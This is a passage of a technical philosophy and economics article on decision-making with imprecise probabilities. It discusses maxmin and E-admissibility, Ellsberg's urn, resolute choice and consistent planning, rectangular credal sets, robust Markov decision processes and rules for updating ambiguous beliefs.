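In *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012), Elga concedes that his criticisms don't apply to maxmin when the agent reasons this way. He credits Teddy Seidenfeld, who had argued this to him by email, and a paper by Nils-Eric Sahlin and Paul Weirich.

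The argument about Sally doesn't apply either. The agent accepts B if it holds A and refuses B if it doesn't, but A hasn't been settled when B is offered, so accepting B leads to different total payoffs in the two cases. If the agent has refused A, it treats B as it would if A had never been offered.

Chandler's *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp* proves that this result holds for any interval. Let $a$ be the lowest probability of $H$ in the set. If $a$ is above 0.4, the lowest expected value of B is $25a - 10$, which is positive, so an agent that had refused A would accept B. If $a$ is 0.4 or less, the measure that gives $H$ probability $a$ makes B worth at most 0, so the lowest expected value of refusing A is at most 0. The lowest expected value of accepting A is at least 5, because the agent can always add B, so it accepts A. The proof assumes that the agent is certain it will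 remember its first choice, keep the same beliefs about $H$ and choose rationally the second time.

One could still raise Elga's complaint about the midpoint rule against maxmin. A maxmin agent will pay up to 10 for the ticket that pays 100 if $H$ is true, and this limit is as exact as the midpoint rule's 45. However, it will sell the same ticket only for 80 or more, so it doesn't behave like an agent with one probability. Bradley (2019), in *A Counterexample to Three Imprecise Decision Theories*, still finds maxmin too precise, because it ranks every pair of options, and one reason for having imprecise beliefs was to let an agent suspend judgement.

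### Rules that permit refusing both

Elga's argument does work against rules that leave some options unranked. E-admissibility permits any act that is best under at least one measure in the set. Suppose the agent expects to make the same decision about B whether or not it holds A. B then adds the same expected value whether the agent accepts or refuses A, so the first choice depends only on A's own value. If $h$ is 0.8, that value is −5, so the agent may refuse A. It may then refuse B too, because B is worth −7.5 if $h$ is 0.1. Refusing both is not the best plan under any single measure, but E-admissibility lets the agent rely on a different measure for each choice.

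Chandler shows that two looser rules have the same defect. *Maximality* excludes an act only if some alternative has a higher expected value under every probability function in the set. *Interval dominance* excludes an act only if some alternative's lowest expected value is higher than the act's highest.

Isaac Levi, who proposed E-admissibility, discussed a similar case in 1985 and accepted the consequence. He did not think the agent had to use the same probability distribution in both choices. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue that Elga's assumptions are too strong. Bradley later summarised their view as being that a theory may permit a sure loss but must not force the agent into one. E-admissibility passes this test because it also allows the agent to accept both bets. But the agent can see before it starts that refusing both is worse than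 accepting both, whether or not $H$ is true. A rule that doesn't advise against refusing both is a poor guide, even if the agent is free to avoid the mistake.

Several philosophers have instead looked for rules that forbid the double refusal:

- Rinard (2015), in *A Decision Theory for Imprecise Probabilities*, borrows from supervaluationism, a theory of vague language on which a vague statement is determinately true only if it is true however one makes its terms precise. Refusing A is permissible under some members of the set and not under others, so it is indeterminate whether the agent may refuse it. The same goes for B. But refusing both is wrong under every member, so it is determinately impermissible.
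- Sarah Moss proposes that an agent "identifies with" one member of its set and maximises expected utility under that member. It can switch to another, but it does so rarely, and two offers made in quick succession leave little time for a switch.
- Sud (2013), in *A forward looking decision rule for imprecise credences*, has the agent avoid any first step that belongs to a sequence no member recommends. Refusing A belongs to such a sequence and accepting A doesn't, so the agent must accept A. Sud then constructs a more elaborate puzzle that he thinks imprecise agents will find harder to escape.

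Bradley argues that these three rules avoid Elga's trap but forbid Ellsberg's choices. Suppose an agent chooses between a bet on red and a bet on black for one draw from the urn. The ball is put back, and the agent immediately chooses between a bet on "red or yellow" and a bet on "black or yellow" for a second draw. No single measure strictly favours both of the usual choices, red and then "black or yellow". Only the measure that gives black exactly 1/3 allows the pair, by making the agent indifferent each time. If the prize for black were even slightly larger, that measure would favour black over red.

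Supporters of these rules could stop defending Ellsberg's choices. They would lose one of the main arguments for credal sets, but they could still argue for them on the grounds that some environments are too complex to be hypotheses.

Bradley's claim that maxmin requires the usual pair whether or not the agent looks ahead is right if the agent evaluates the two bets separately, but not if it adds each new bet to those it already holds. Red with "black or yellow" has a total expected value of 1/3 + 2/3 = 1, and black with "red or yellow" has a total of $p + (1 - p) = 1$, since both draws come from the same urn. Each of the other two combinations has a worst-case total of only 2/3. An agent that adds up its bets and looks ahead is therefore indifferent between the usual pair and its mirror image, so maxmin permits the usual pair here but doesn't require it.

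### Seidenfeld's objection to maxmin

In 1988 Seidenfeld compared two ways of loosening expected utility theory. Maxmin gives up the independence axiom, while E-admissibility keeps it and gives up the complete ranking of options. He argued that giving up independence while keeping a complete ranking leads to incoherence in sequential choice. If we replace part of a decision tree with something the agent would find equally good on reaching that point, the value of the whole tree can change.

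For example, suppose that drawing yellow from the urn pays 1, and that an agent who hears "not yellow" automatically gets a bet on black. After the news, that bet has a lower expectation of 0, so the agent would be equally content with nothing. Before the news, however, replacing the bet with nothing reduces the lower expectation of the whole game from 2/3 to 0. The agent therefore cares a great deal in advance about a substitution to which it will later be indifferent.

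An agent that has a complete ranking of its options and satisfies independence would not have this problem, and it would not make Ellsberg's choices either. Seidenfeld preferred to give up the complete ranking, but the rules that do so are the ones open to Elga's betting objection. In 2004 he also criticised maxmin because it can give free information a negative value.

### Unwanted news and sunk costs

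In their 2009 article *The ambiguity aversion literature*, Al-Najjar and Weinstein make a similar criticism of everyone who treats Ellsberg's choices as rational. They argue that this view commits its supporters to behaviour most economists would call irrational, such as avoiding information or responding to sunk costs.

The urn game shows how the two are connected. If the agent drops its plan to bet on black after hearing "not yellow", it has a reason to avoid the announcement. If it keeps its plan, its choice depends on a payoff it can no longer receive. It bets on black if yellow would have paid 1 but on red if yellow would have paid nothing, even though the available bets and its information about the ball are the same in both cases. Elga's argument about Sally rests on the same idea, that an agent's history should not matter when two choices offer the same prospects.

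Siniscalchi's reply to the first of these charges is that the agent avoids the news only to gain commitment. A maxmin agent can value information. In the two-coin example, suppose the second coin's chance of heads is between 0.6 and 0.9, and a ticket costs 0.50 and pays 1 if the coins match. Buying the ticket before looking at the fair coin has an expected gain of exactly 0. If the agent looks first and buys only after heads, its expected gain is at least 0.05.

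This makes avoiding news look less strange. People who keep no sweets in the house also give up options to prevent a choice they expect to regret. But their tastes change when the sweets are in front of them, whereas the maxmin agent wants the same things throughout and has only learned something true. Siniscalchi explains why an agent with these preferences would pay for commitment, but that doesn't settle whether the preferences are reasonable, and Al-Najjar and Weinstein can still argue that they aren't.

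### Planning around the later choice

An agent whose preferences will change can at least predict the change. *Consistent planning*, which the economist Robert Strotz proposed in the 1950s for people whose tastes shift over time, uses these predictions to choose a plan by backward induction. The agent starts with the last choices in the decision tree and works out what it will prefer at each one, using the beliefs it will have by then. It rules out every other option there. Then it moves back one step and chooses among the remaining plans, using its beliefs at that earlier point.

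Siniscalchi gave this procedure an axiomatic basis in *Dynamic Choice under Ambiguity* (2011). His main axiom, Sophistication, is a weaker form of dynamic consistency. It requires the agent to foresee which options it will reject later and to be indifferent now to removing them from the tree. The theory works with any updating rule and any attitude to ambiguity.

In the urn game, a consistent planner predicts that it will prefer red after "not yellow", so it rules out black. The lower expectation of the only remaining plan is 1/3.

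A naive agent, which plans without predicting its own change of mind, can do much worse. Suppose it holds a contract that pays 1 on red or yellow, and a trader offers to exchange this for one that pays 1 on black or yellow, for a fee of 0.3. The agent values the new contract at 2/3 and the old one at 1/3, so it pays. If it then learns that the ball isn't yellow, the trader offers to reverse the exchange for another 0.3. The agent now values the red contract at 1/3 and the black one at 0, so it pays again and ends up with its original contract, 0.6 poorer. If the ball is yellow, both contracts pay 1 and the agent has wasted 0.3. Whatever the colour, it would have done better to refuse the first exchange.

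A consistent planner would refuse the first exchange because it foresees the second, and the two together are worth about −0.27 at worst, compared with 1/3 for keeping the contract. So an agent whose preferences change can avoid a certain loss if it foresees the change. Critics need some other reason to call the consistent planner irrational, and the obvious one is that it accepts 1/3 when a plan worth 2/3 was available.

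### Keeping to the plan

*Resolute choice*, which the philosopher Edward McClennen defended in a 1990 book, is the policy of adopting the best plan and carrying it out, even if another option looks better when the time comes. In the urn game, a resolute agent bets on black and secures 2/3 without needing a device to bind itself.

| Agent | Plan before the announcement | Bet after "not yellow" | Lower expectation beforehand of what it does | Chance of winning the game |
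|---|---|---|---|---|
| naive | black | red | 1/3 | $1 - p$ |
| consistent planner | red | red | 1/3 | $1 - p$ |
| resolute | black | black | 2/3 | 2/3 |

Resolute choice also solves the problem that Elga's bets pose for E-admissibility. Every plan that is best under some measure in the set includes at least one of the two bets, so an agent that picks such a plan and follows it never refuses both.

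McClennen and David Gauthier, another defender of the idea, appeal to cases in which people who keep to their plans satisfy their desires better than people who don't. The urn supports this argument less well than the figures 2/3 and 1/3 suggest. An agent that bets on red wins the game with probability $1 - p$, which is above 2/3 if the urn holds fewer than 30 black balls and equals 1 if it holds none. In Elga's problem, by contrast, refusing both bets is worse than accepting both, whatever happens. The resolute agent in the urn game does better only as judged by its lower expectation before the announcement, and an agent that has just heard "not yellow" may ask why it should still use that standard.

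Elga presses this question in Sally's case. He finds it mysterious why breaking a plan should count against an otherwise acceptable option if she doesn't mind breaking her plans. Michael Bratman makes a related objection, adapted from J. J. C. Smart's complaint against rule utilitarians, who tell people to follow a generally useful rule even when breaking it would do more good. Smart called this rule worship, and Bratman thinks resolute choosers treat their plans in much the same way. McClennen and Laura DeHelian replied to Bratman in 1993, and the dispute has produced a large literature.

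A resolute maxmin agent has some reason to keep to its plan. It chose black because of the payoff on yellow, knowing that yellow might not come up. But if it updates prior by prior, its later preferences ignore that payoff, so it has to act against those preferences to follow the plan. Update rules like Hanany and Klibanoff's would avoid this conflict.

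## Which sets of probabilities stay consistent under ordinary updating?

An agent that uses the maxmin rule and prior-by-prior updating can still carry out its plans if its credal set has the right shape for the information it expects. Epstein and Schneider identified that shape in their model, *recursive multiple priors*, where information arrives in a fixed order that the agent knows from the start. At each date the agent knows which event in a list has occurred, and later lists only subdivide the events in earlier ones. Mathematicians call this sequence of lists a *filtration*. In the urn game, the agent first learns whether the ball is yellow, then learns its exact colour.

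The theorems that force a single prior assume dynamic consistency for every event. They don't apply here because the agent needs dynamic consistency only for events on the schedule.

### Pasting measures together

Suppose the next announcement will reveal which one of the events $E_1, \dots, E_n$ has occurred. We can split any measure $P$ into its *marginal*, which is the list of probabilities $P(E_i)$, and its *conditionals* $P(\cdot \mid E_i)$. Pasting builds a new measure from the parts of several old ones. It takes the marginal from $P_0$ and the conditional for each $E_i$ from a possibly different measure $P_i$:

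$$Q(A) = \sum_i P_0(E_i)\, P_i(A \mid E_i)$$

A credal set is *rectangular* for this announcement if every measure we can paste together from its members is already a member. With several announcements, the condition must hold at each point on the schedule. Each part of a measure in a rectangular set can take any value in its range whatever the other parts are, like the coordinates of a point in a rectangle.

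The urn's credal set isn't like this. Let $q$ be the probability of "not yellow" and $r$ the probability of red given "not yellow". Each ranges from 1/3 to 1, but the agent knows that a third of the balls are red, so $qr = 1/3$ for every measure in the set. An urn with many black balls has a high $q$ and a low $r$. If we take $q = 1/3$ from the urn with no black balls and $r = 1/3$ from the urn with no yellow ones, the pasted measure gives red a probability of 1/9. That would mean the urn has 10 red balls, but the agent knows it has 30.

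### Why the minimum splits

Write $\underline{E}_i[f]$ for the lowest expected value of $f$ after learning $E_i$, and assume that every member of $C$ gives each $E_i$ a positive probability. If $C$ is rectangular, then

$$\min_{P \in C} E_P[f] \;=\; \min_{P_0, \dots, P_n \in C}\ \sum_i P_0(E_i)\, E_{P_i}[f \mid E_i] \;=\; \min_{P_0 \in C}\ \sum_i P_0(E_i)\, \underline{E}_i[f]$$

The first step uses rectangularity, which makes minimizing over $C$ the same as minimizing over all the pasted measures. The second step works because we can choose each conditional without affecting the others and the weights are positive, so minimizing each term minimizes the sum.

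If a set isn't rectangular, the left side may be larger than the right, because the set may have no single member that is worst in every event. For the urn bet on "black or yellow", the left side is 2/3 and the right side is 0.

Dynamic consistency follows. Let $f$ and $g$ agree outside $E_1$. If $\underline{E}_1[f] \geq \underline{E}_1[g]$, the sum for $f$ is at least as large as the sum for $g$ under every $P_0$, so $f$ is at least as good beforehand. If the inequality is strict, take the $P_0$ that is worst for $f$. The sum for $g$ is strictly smaller under the same $P_0$, so $g$ is strictly worse beforehand. Payoffs outside $E_1$ may affect which $P_0$ is worst, but they can't change which act is better.

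Conversely, suppose a maxmin agent updates prior by prior and is dynamically consistent for each $E_i$. We can replace the payoffs of $f$ inside each $E_i$ with a sure payoff of $\underline{E}_i[f]$. The agent would be indifferent to each replacement after learning $E_i$, so it must also be indifferent beforehand. The new act pays a constant amount within each event, so its lower expectation is the last expression in the formula above. Every act therefore has the same lower expectation under $C$ as under the set of all pasted measures. Both sets are closed and convex, and Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem allows only one such set for a given ranking, so the two are equal and $C$ is rectangular.

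The formula also rules out dilation. It makes the lower probability of an event $A$ an average of the lower probabilities of $A$ after each possible result, and these can't all be below their average. In the example with a fair coin and a coin of unknown bias, pasting lets the chance of a match be $a$ after heads and $b$ after tails, with $a$ and $b$ anywhere in [0, 1]. The chance of a match before the agent looks is then $(a+b)/2$, which can also be anything from 0 to 1. An agent with this larger set avoids dilation only because its belief about a match starts out as vague as looking would have made it, so it refuses to pay 0.40 for the ticket both before and after looking.

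### The axioms and the theorem

Epstein and Schneider's agent consumes something in every period up to a final date, so it ranks whole plans rather than single payoffs. They impose five axioms:

- *Conditional preference*: consequentialism holds at every point on the schedule.
- *Multiple priors*: each of these rankings satisfies Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms, adapted to plans.
- *Risk preference*: the agent's taste for outcomes with known odds doesn't change with the date or the state.
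- *Dynamic consistency*: if two plans agree up to now and one will be at least as good in every state next period, it is at least as good now. If it will be strictly better in some event that matters to the agent, it is strictly better now.
- *Full support*: the agent treats no event on the schedule as impossible.

The axioms hold exactly when there are a closed, convex and rectangular set of measures, a discount factor $\beta$ and a utility function $u$ such that the agent always maximises the lowest expected discounted utility across the set, which it updates prior by prior. Every measure in the set must give positive probability to every event on the schedule. The set and the discount factor are unique. In this theorem, prior-by-prior updating follows from the axioms, just as Bayes' rule follows from expected utility and dynamic consistency.

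The value of a plan $h$ then satisfies a recursive formula:

$$V_t(h) = u(h_t) + \beta \min_{m \in M_t} E_m\big[V_{t+1}(h)\big]$$

Here $M_t$ is the set of probabilities the agent considers for the next announcement alone. The agent can start at the last date and work backwards, taking the minimum over one $M_t$ at a time.

The modeller can choose these one-step sets freely. Each choice generates exactly one rectangular set, and every rectangular set arises this way. An economist can therefore write down beliefs about the next step, often without computing the full set.

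Epstein and Schneider's simplest example is an ambiguous random walk, a quantity that moves up or down by 1 in each period, with a probability of rising between $(1-k)/2$ and $(1+k)/2$. If $k$ is 0.2, the range is 0.4 to 0.6. Suppose a ticket pays 1 if the first two moves go the same way. If the probability of a rise were fixed at an unknown $\theta$, the ticket would win with probability $\theta^2 + (1-\theta)^2$, which is at least 1/2. An agent who uses the rectangular set doesn't assume that the two moves share a bias. The probability of a rise can be 0.4 after a rise and 0.6 after a fall, so the ticket's worst-case value is only 0.4.

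### Making the urn rectangular

Every credal set has a smallest rectangular set that contains it, its *rectangular hull*. For the urn, the hull consists of all the measures

$$\big(\,qr,\ \ q(1-r),\ \ 1-q\,\big) \qquad \text{with } q \text{ and } r \text{ each anywhere in } [1/3,\ 1]$$

where the entries are the probabilities of red, black and yellow. Black and yellow still range from 0 to 2/3. But red, which had a probability of exactly 1/3, now ranges from 1/9 to 1. (The theorem strictly requires every colour to have a positive probability, so we should think of the ends of these intervals as limits.)

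| Bet on | Lower expectation, original set | Lower expectation, hull | Lower expectation after "not yellow", either set |
|---|---|---|---|
| red | 1/3 | 1/9 | 1/3 |
| black | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| red or yellow | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| black or yellow | 2/3 | 0 | 0 |

The last column is the same for both sets because pasting adds no new conditionals. In the urn game, the agent now plans to bet on red if the ball isn't yellow, and it does so. It would pay nothing for a device that binds it to its plan, and it has no reason to avoid the announcement.

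In exchange, it gives up one of Ellsberg's two usual choices. It still prefers red to black, by 1/9 to 0, but it now prefers "red or yellow" to "black or yellow", by 1/3 to 0. This is unavoidable because an agent that satisfies both dynamic consistency and consequentialism for the event "not yellow" must obey the sure-thing principle for that event.

*Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality* (Bastianello, Faro and Santos, 2020) points out a more surprising reversal, between the bet on red and the bet on "black or yellow". The agent knows that the first wins with probability 1/3 and the second with probability 2/3, so neither involves Knightian uncertainty. Yet with the hull, the bet on red has value 1/9 and the bet on "black or yellow" has value 0, so the agent picks the bet that is half as likely to win.

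How bad this gets depends on how wide the original set was. In the narrower set that Epstein and Schneider used, the probability of black lies between 1/6 and 1/2. The hull then lets $q$ range from 1/2 to 5/6 and $r$ from 2/5 to 2/3, so the probability of red ranges from 1/5 to 5/9. "Red or yellow" is worth 1/2 and "black or yellow" is worth 4/9, so the agent prefers the first, which still reverses Ellsberg's second choice. But the agent ranks the two bets with known odds correctly, because the bet on red is worth only 1/5, less than "black or yellow".

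In the urn game, the agent with the hull bets on red, as does the consistent planner, which keeps the original set. The two differ when there is nothing to decide after the announcement. Suppose each already holds a ticket on "black or yellow". The consistent planner values it at 2/3. The agent with the hull (for the full range of compositions) would sell it for 0.1, only because someone is going to say whether the ball is yellow before revealing its colour.

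### Whether the cost is acceptable

Epstein and Schneider acknowledge the reversal and conclude that ambiguity makes dynamic consistency problematic in some settings. They argue that the problem arises only when people have firm intuitions about acts whose payoffs the next announcement won't settle. A bet on "black or yellow" is one such act, since its payoff still depends on the colour after "not yellow" is announced. In much of macroeconomics and finance, they argue, people naturally form beliefs about the next step, as in the random walk, and have no competing intuitions about the whole sequence. They add that a model without dynamic consistency leaves behaviour unexplained until someone specifies how the agent's earlier and later selves resolve their conflict.

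They also distinguish the probability laws an agent considers possible from the set of priors that represents its preferences. The second set reflects the agent's backward reasoning as well as its information. On this reading, an agent can know that the urn holds 30 red balls and still make decisions with a set that includes measures that would fit an urn with 10 or 90.

Their example is an agent that considers every law within a fixed total relative entropy of a reference model. This set isn't rectangular, because a law that departs a long way from the reference on one branch of the tree has to stay closer to it on others, and pasting can exceed that shared limit. They would build a rectangular set from the one-step beliefs the original set implies. They see no intuitive choice that the enlarged set contradicts in this case, though they admit they can't prove there isn't one.

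The distinction answers the complaint that the agent has forgotten how many red balls there are, but it doesn't change the agent's choices, which still come from the larger set. How much that matters depends on why someone uses credal sets. If the purpose was to defend Ellsberg's choices, the defence fails as soon as the agent expects to learn whether the ball is yellow. People worried about an environment too complex to model may be happier with pasting, because they often have no reason to assume that the same unknown bias operates after every history.

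### A different order of news

Suppose the announcement is about red instead of yellow. Every member of the urn's original set gives red a probability of 1/3, and the share of black among the other balls can be anything from 0 to 1. Since all the members have the same marginal, pasting produces no new distributions, and the original set is already rectangular for this announcement. The agent can therefore make both of Ellsberg's usual choices and remain consistent.

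The hull we built for the yellow announcement is not rectangular for the red one. One of its members gives red a probability of 1/9, and another gives black a probability of 1 if the ball isn't red. Pasting these together gives black a probability of 8/9, but no measure in the hull gives it more than 2/3. Enlarging a set to restore consistency for one schedule of announcements can therefore make it inconsistent for another.

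The only closed set that contains the original one and is rectangular for both announcements is the set of all measures on the three colours. This set represents total ignorance, and under it all four of Ellsberg's bets are worth 0. Repeated pasting enlarges the original set towards it. Pasting the hull for red produces the set of all measures that give red a probability of at least 1/9. Pasting that set for yellow lowers the minimum to 1/81, another round lowers it to 1/6561, and further rounds bring it closer to 0.

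### Risk measures and robust control

Mathematicians in finance found the same condition while studying capital requirements. A *coherent risk measure* gives the amount of capital a bank should hold against a position. It is the worst expected loss over a set of test measures, so apart from the sign it is a lower expectation. A regulator who reviews the position as news arrives will want the requirements to be *time-consistent*, meaning that if one position will need at least as much capital as another whatever happens tomorrow, it should need at least as much today. Freddy Delbaen, Frank Riedel, and Philippe Artzner with his co-authors studied when this holds. The set of test measures has to be stable under pasting, meaning that we can follow one measure up to some date and then switch to the conditionals of another without leaving the set. Delbaen's version also allows the switching date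 to depend on what has happened so far.

The condition is just as important in robust *Markov decision processes*. In an ordinary Markov decision process, an agent observes a state, takes an action, collects a reward and moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. In the robust version, the agent knows only a set $\mathcal{P}$ of possible transition probabilities and tries to maximize its worst-case total reward. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) defines $\mathcal{P}$ as *s-rectangular* if it is a Cartesian product with one factor for each state. An imagined adversary can then choose the transitions out of one state without restricting its choices in any other.

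With such a set, the worst-case value $v(s)$ of starting in state $s$ and following a fixed policy $\pi$ solves

$$v(s) = \min_{P \in \mathcal{P}} \sum_{a} \pi(s,a) \sum_{s'} P(s,a,s')\,\big[\,r(s,a,s') + \gamma\, v(s')\,\big]$$

where $\pi(s,a)$ is the probability that the policy takes action $a$, $r$ is the reward and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. This is the recursive formula again, with states in place of dates. It works because the adversary's problem is itself an ordinary decision process, in which the "actions" are transition probabilities. A computer can solve the equation by starting from any guess and applying the right-hand side repeatedly, which multiplies the largest possible error by at most $\gamma$ each time.

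Grand-Clément shows that without rectangularity, finding the worst-case value of even one fixed policy is NP-hard in general, so there is probably no efficient method. The best policy may also have to depend on the past, even if there are only two possible sets of transition probabilities. *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) cites a proof that s-rectangularity is necessary for dynamic programming to work in full generality. Looser conditions support only weaker forms of dynamic programming.

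The two coins show what an engineer gives up by using an s-rectangular set. Suppose the fair coin sends the agent to a state called "heads" or one called "tails". If the same unknown $\theta$ governs both states, the ticket is worth 1/2. An s-rectangular set lets the adversary pick a different $\theta$ in each state, so the ticket is worth 0. The set with the shared $\theta$ is convex, but it isn't s-rectangular, so convexity does not guarantee rectangularity.

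*Vector Bellman Theory for Multichain Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2026) connects these literatures by linking rectangular transition sets to recursive multiple priors and to risk measures for Markov processes. Economists accept the extra pessimism to keep plans consistent, while engineers accept it mostly because it makes the problem solvable.

### Adding experts

Bastianello and colleagues ask what could justify enlarging the set of probabilities. They imagine a government advised by a panel of experts, each with a probability measure. The government follows Bewley's rule when the experts all agree and goes by the worst case when they don't. Using the worst case can make the government's plans inconsistent, so the researchers look for rules on which new experts to admit.

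*Prudence* requires that the original experts keep their vetoes, so the larger panel never agrees on anything the original panel disputed. *Coherence* requires that the original panel's verdicts still hold for bets on the announcement itself and, once the announcement has been made, for all acts. A new expert is then acceptable only if some original expert shares their probabilities for the announcement and, after each possible announcement, some original expert shares their updated beliefs. The matching experts need not be the same.

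The original panel already meets these conditions, so the conditions alone don't restore consistency. The paper's main result is that adding every acceptable expert to the panel produces exactly the rectangular hull. The hull is therefore the largest set that meets the conditions and the smallest rectangular set that contains the original panel.

For the urn, the new experts include one who thinks there are 10 red, 20 black and 60 yellow balls, and another who thinks all 90 are red. Bastianello and colleagues say that the reversed ranking of the two bets with known odds reflects an increase in ambiguity. They also quote Ghirardato, Maccheroni and Marinacci, who instead concluded from such cases that dynamic consistency is compelling only for comparisons that ambiguity doesn't affect. The second view seems easier to defend for the urn, because the prospect of an announcement gives nobody a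 new reason to doubt that there are 30 red balls. The extra ambiguity therefore comes from the wish for consistency rather than from the evidence.

### Preferences other than maxmin

A natural hope is that a less extreme rule than maxmin would make consistency cheaper. In the *smooth ambiguity* model of Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji, the agent assigns a weight $\pi(P)$ to each measure and averages a function of the expected values:

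$$V(f) = \sum_{P} \pi(P)\; \varphi\big(E_P[f]\big)$$

If $\varphi$ is concave, the agent dislikes having its expected value depend on which measure is right, but it doesn't consider only the worst measure.

*Dynamic Consistency and Rectangularity for the Smooth Ambiguity Model* (Savochkin, Shklyaev and Galatenko, 2022) determines when such an agent satisfies dynamic consistency and consequentialism for a single announcement with two possible results. Under some technical assumptions, the agent satisfies both in only three cases: there is no ambiguity about the announcement, there is no ambiguity about what follows it, or $\varphi$ is exponential. An exponential $\varphi$ has the form $-k e^{-\gamma z} + c$ with positive $k$ and $\gamma$, which means that adding the same amount of utility to every outcome doesn't change the agent's aversion to ambiguity.

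In the exponential case, the beliefs must also satisfy a condition similar to rectangularity, which is that the agent's ranking of acts within an event must not depend on how probable the event is. The beliefs about the urn violate this condition because, as the probability of "not yellow" rises, the share of red among the non-yellow balls falls, and bets on red become less attractive relative to bets on black.

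Marinacci, Principi and Stanca (2026), in *Recursive Preferences and Ambiguity Attitudes*, generalise rectangularity so that it no longer refers to sets of measures. They use *certainty equivalents*, functions that convert an uncertain utility into a sure one that the agent likes equally well. Let $I_0$ do this for the whole future and $I_{+1}$ for the next shock alone. *Generalised rectangularity* is the equation

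$$I_0\Big(\sum_{t \geq 1} \beta^t u(h_t)\Big) = \beta\, I_{+1}\Big(s \mapsto \tfrac{1}{\beta}\, I_0\Big(\sum_{t \geq 1} \beta^t u(h^s_t)\Big)\Big)$$

where $h^s$ is the plan $h$ once the agent knows that the first shock was $s$. Valuing the future in one go must give the same answer as valuing it after each possible shock and then combining the results. If both functions are ordinary expectations, this is the law of iterated expectations. If both are minima over credal sets, it is the splitting of the minimum that we proved above.

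The main theorem concerns agents with recursive preferences that are also *monotone*, meaning that the agent likes one plan at least as much as another if the first gives an equally good or better stream of outcomes in every state. For these agents, both certainty equivalents must rise by exactly $c$ when every utility rises by $c$. Maxmin has this property, but the smooth model generally has it only when $\varphi$ is exponential. If the agent also likes to hedge, it must have *variational preferences*. It then values an act $f$ at the minimum of $E_P[f] + c(P)$ over all measures $P$, where the penalty $c(P)$ is higher for measures the agent finds less plausible. Maxmin is the special case in which the penalty is zero inside the credal set and infinite outside it.

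Marinacci and colleagues suggest using the equation as an experimental test. A researcher would first estimate $I_0$ from choices people make in advance, then check whether any function $I_{+1}$ solves the equation. If one does, the preferences are dynamically consistent. This version of the test assumes that beliefs about the next shock never change. When people learn from what they observe, the researcher has to check a separate equation for every possible history.

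## Can the updating rule be changed instead of the set?

An agent that adopts the rectangular hull has to act as if the urn might hold 10 red balls, or 90. If it wants to keep believing that there are 30, it can use its original credal set and change how it updates the set. Most of the updating rules that economists have proposed discard some of the measures and apply Bayes' rule to the rest, but they differ in which measures they discard.

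### Filling in the missing payoff

We can read the later preferences of an expected-utility maximiser off its earlier ones. To find out how it will rank $f$ and $g$ after $E$, we give both acts the same payoff $h$ outside $E$ and ask which it prefers now. By the sure-thing principle, the choice of $h$ makes no difference. For a maxmin agent it does, so Gilboa and Schmeidler proposed in 1993 that the agent pick one $h$ and use it every time:

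$$f \succsim_E g \iff f_E h \succsim g_E h$$

Gilboa and Schmeidler argued for setting $h$ to the best possible outcome. As Pires explains, the agent then evaluates its options as though it would have won the best prize if $E$ had not occurred. Learning that $E$ occurred is therefore a disappointment, and Gilboa and Schmeidler thought this pessimism suited an agent that dislikes uncertainty.

If payoffs run from 0 to 1, an act $f$ completed by 1 outside $E$ has the lower expectation

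$$\min_{P \in C} E_P[f_E 1] \;=\; 1 - \max_{P \in C}\, P(E)\,\big(1 - E_P[f \mid E]\big)$$

so the worst measure is the one with the largest expected shortfall inside $E$. Let $E$ be "not yellow", and let $f$ pay $r$ on red and $b$ on black. The shortfall is $(1-r)/3 + (1-b)p$. Since $b$ is at most 1, this is largest at $p = 2/3$ for every act. That measure describes an urn with no yellow balls, and it is the only one in the set that gives "not yellow" a probability of 1. The lower expectation works out as $r/3 + 2b/3$, which is the ordinary expected value of $f$ when black has probability 2/3. The agent has gone from a very imprecise belief to an exact one.

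This is *maximum-likelihood updating*, in which the agent keeps only the measures that gave the observed event the highest probability and updates those by Bayes' rule. It matches the fixed-payoff rule whenever a *capacity* can also represent the agent's preferences. A capacity gives each event a number that never falls as the event grows, but the numbers for two disjoint events needn't add up to the number for their union. The urn's lower probabilities form a capacity that meets this condition. For such beliefs, maximum-likelihood updating also matches the Dempster-Shafer rule, which statisticians had developed earlier for a theory of evidence.

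Setting $h$ to the worst outcome gives another rule, which *Consequentialism and Dynamic Consistency in Updating Ambiguous Beliefs* (Asano and Kojima, 2018) calls naive Bayes updating. In the urn example, this rule keeps only the measure with no black balls. By Pires's axiom, prior-by-prior updating amounts to completing each act with the sure payoff that the agent will find as good as the act after learning $E$, so the payoff outside $E$ varies from act to act.

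| Rule | Urns kept after "not yellow" | Value of red | Value of black | Keeps its plan if yellow pays 1 | Keeps its plan if yellow pays 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| naive Bayes | no black balls | 1 | 0 | no | yes |
| prior-by-prior | all | 1/3 | 0 | no | yes |
| Dempster-Shafer | no yellow balls | 1/3 | 2/3 | yes | no |

In the urn game that pays 1 on yellow, the Dempster-Shafer agent plans to bet on black and does so. If yellow pays nothing, it plans to bet on red but switches to black after the announcement, so it would pay up to 1/3 to avoid hearing it. The prior-by-prior agent would pay the same in the first game. All three rules satisfy consequentialism, because none of them uses the payoff the agent would actually have received if the ball had been yellow. Each must therefore make the agent abandon its plan in one game or the other.

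Maximum-likelihood updating can also make an agent too confident after little evidence. Suppose an agent knows nothing about a coin's bias, and its credal set contains a measure for every prior over the bias. If it sees one toss land heads, it keeps only the measure that gave heads a probability of 1, so it becomes certain that every later toss will land heads. Under prior-by-prior updating, the agent can instead learn too little. Even after a thousand heads, the probability of another could be any number above 0.

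Hill (2019), in *Updating Confidence in Beliefs*, proposes a rule that includes both of these rules as special cases and, he says, avoids their problems with complete ignorance. The agent holds some conditional beliefs with more confidence than others, and gives up only the less confident ones when it receives new information. *Robust Maximum Likelihood Updating* describes an agent that ranks acts with a single benchmark prior before news arrives. The agent then uses maximum likelihood to revise the benchmark within a set of plausible priors, keeping its behaviour as dynamically consistent as possible.

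### Using the payoff that was really at stake

The obvious fix is to let $h$ be the actual payoff outside $E$. Mark Machina and David Schmeidler studied a rule of this kind in 1992. It preserves the agent's ranking of all acts that agree outside $E$, so the agent never wants to change its plan.

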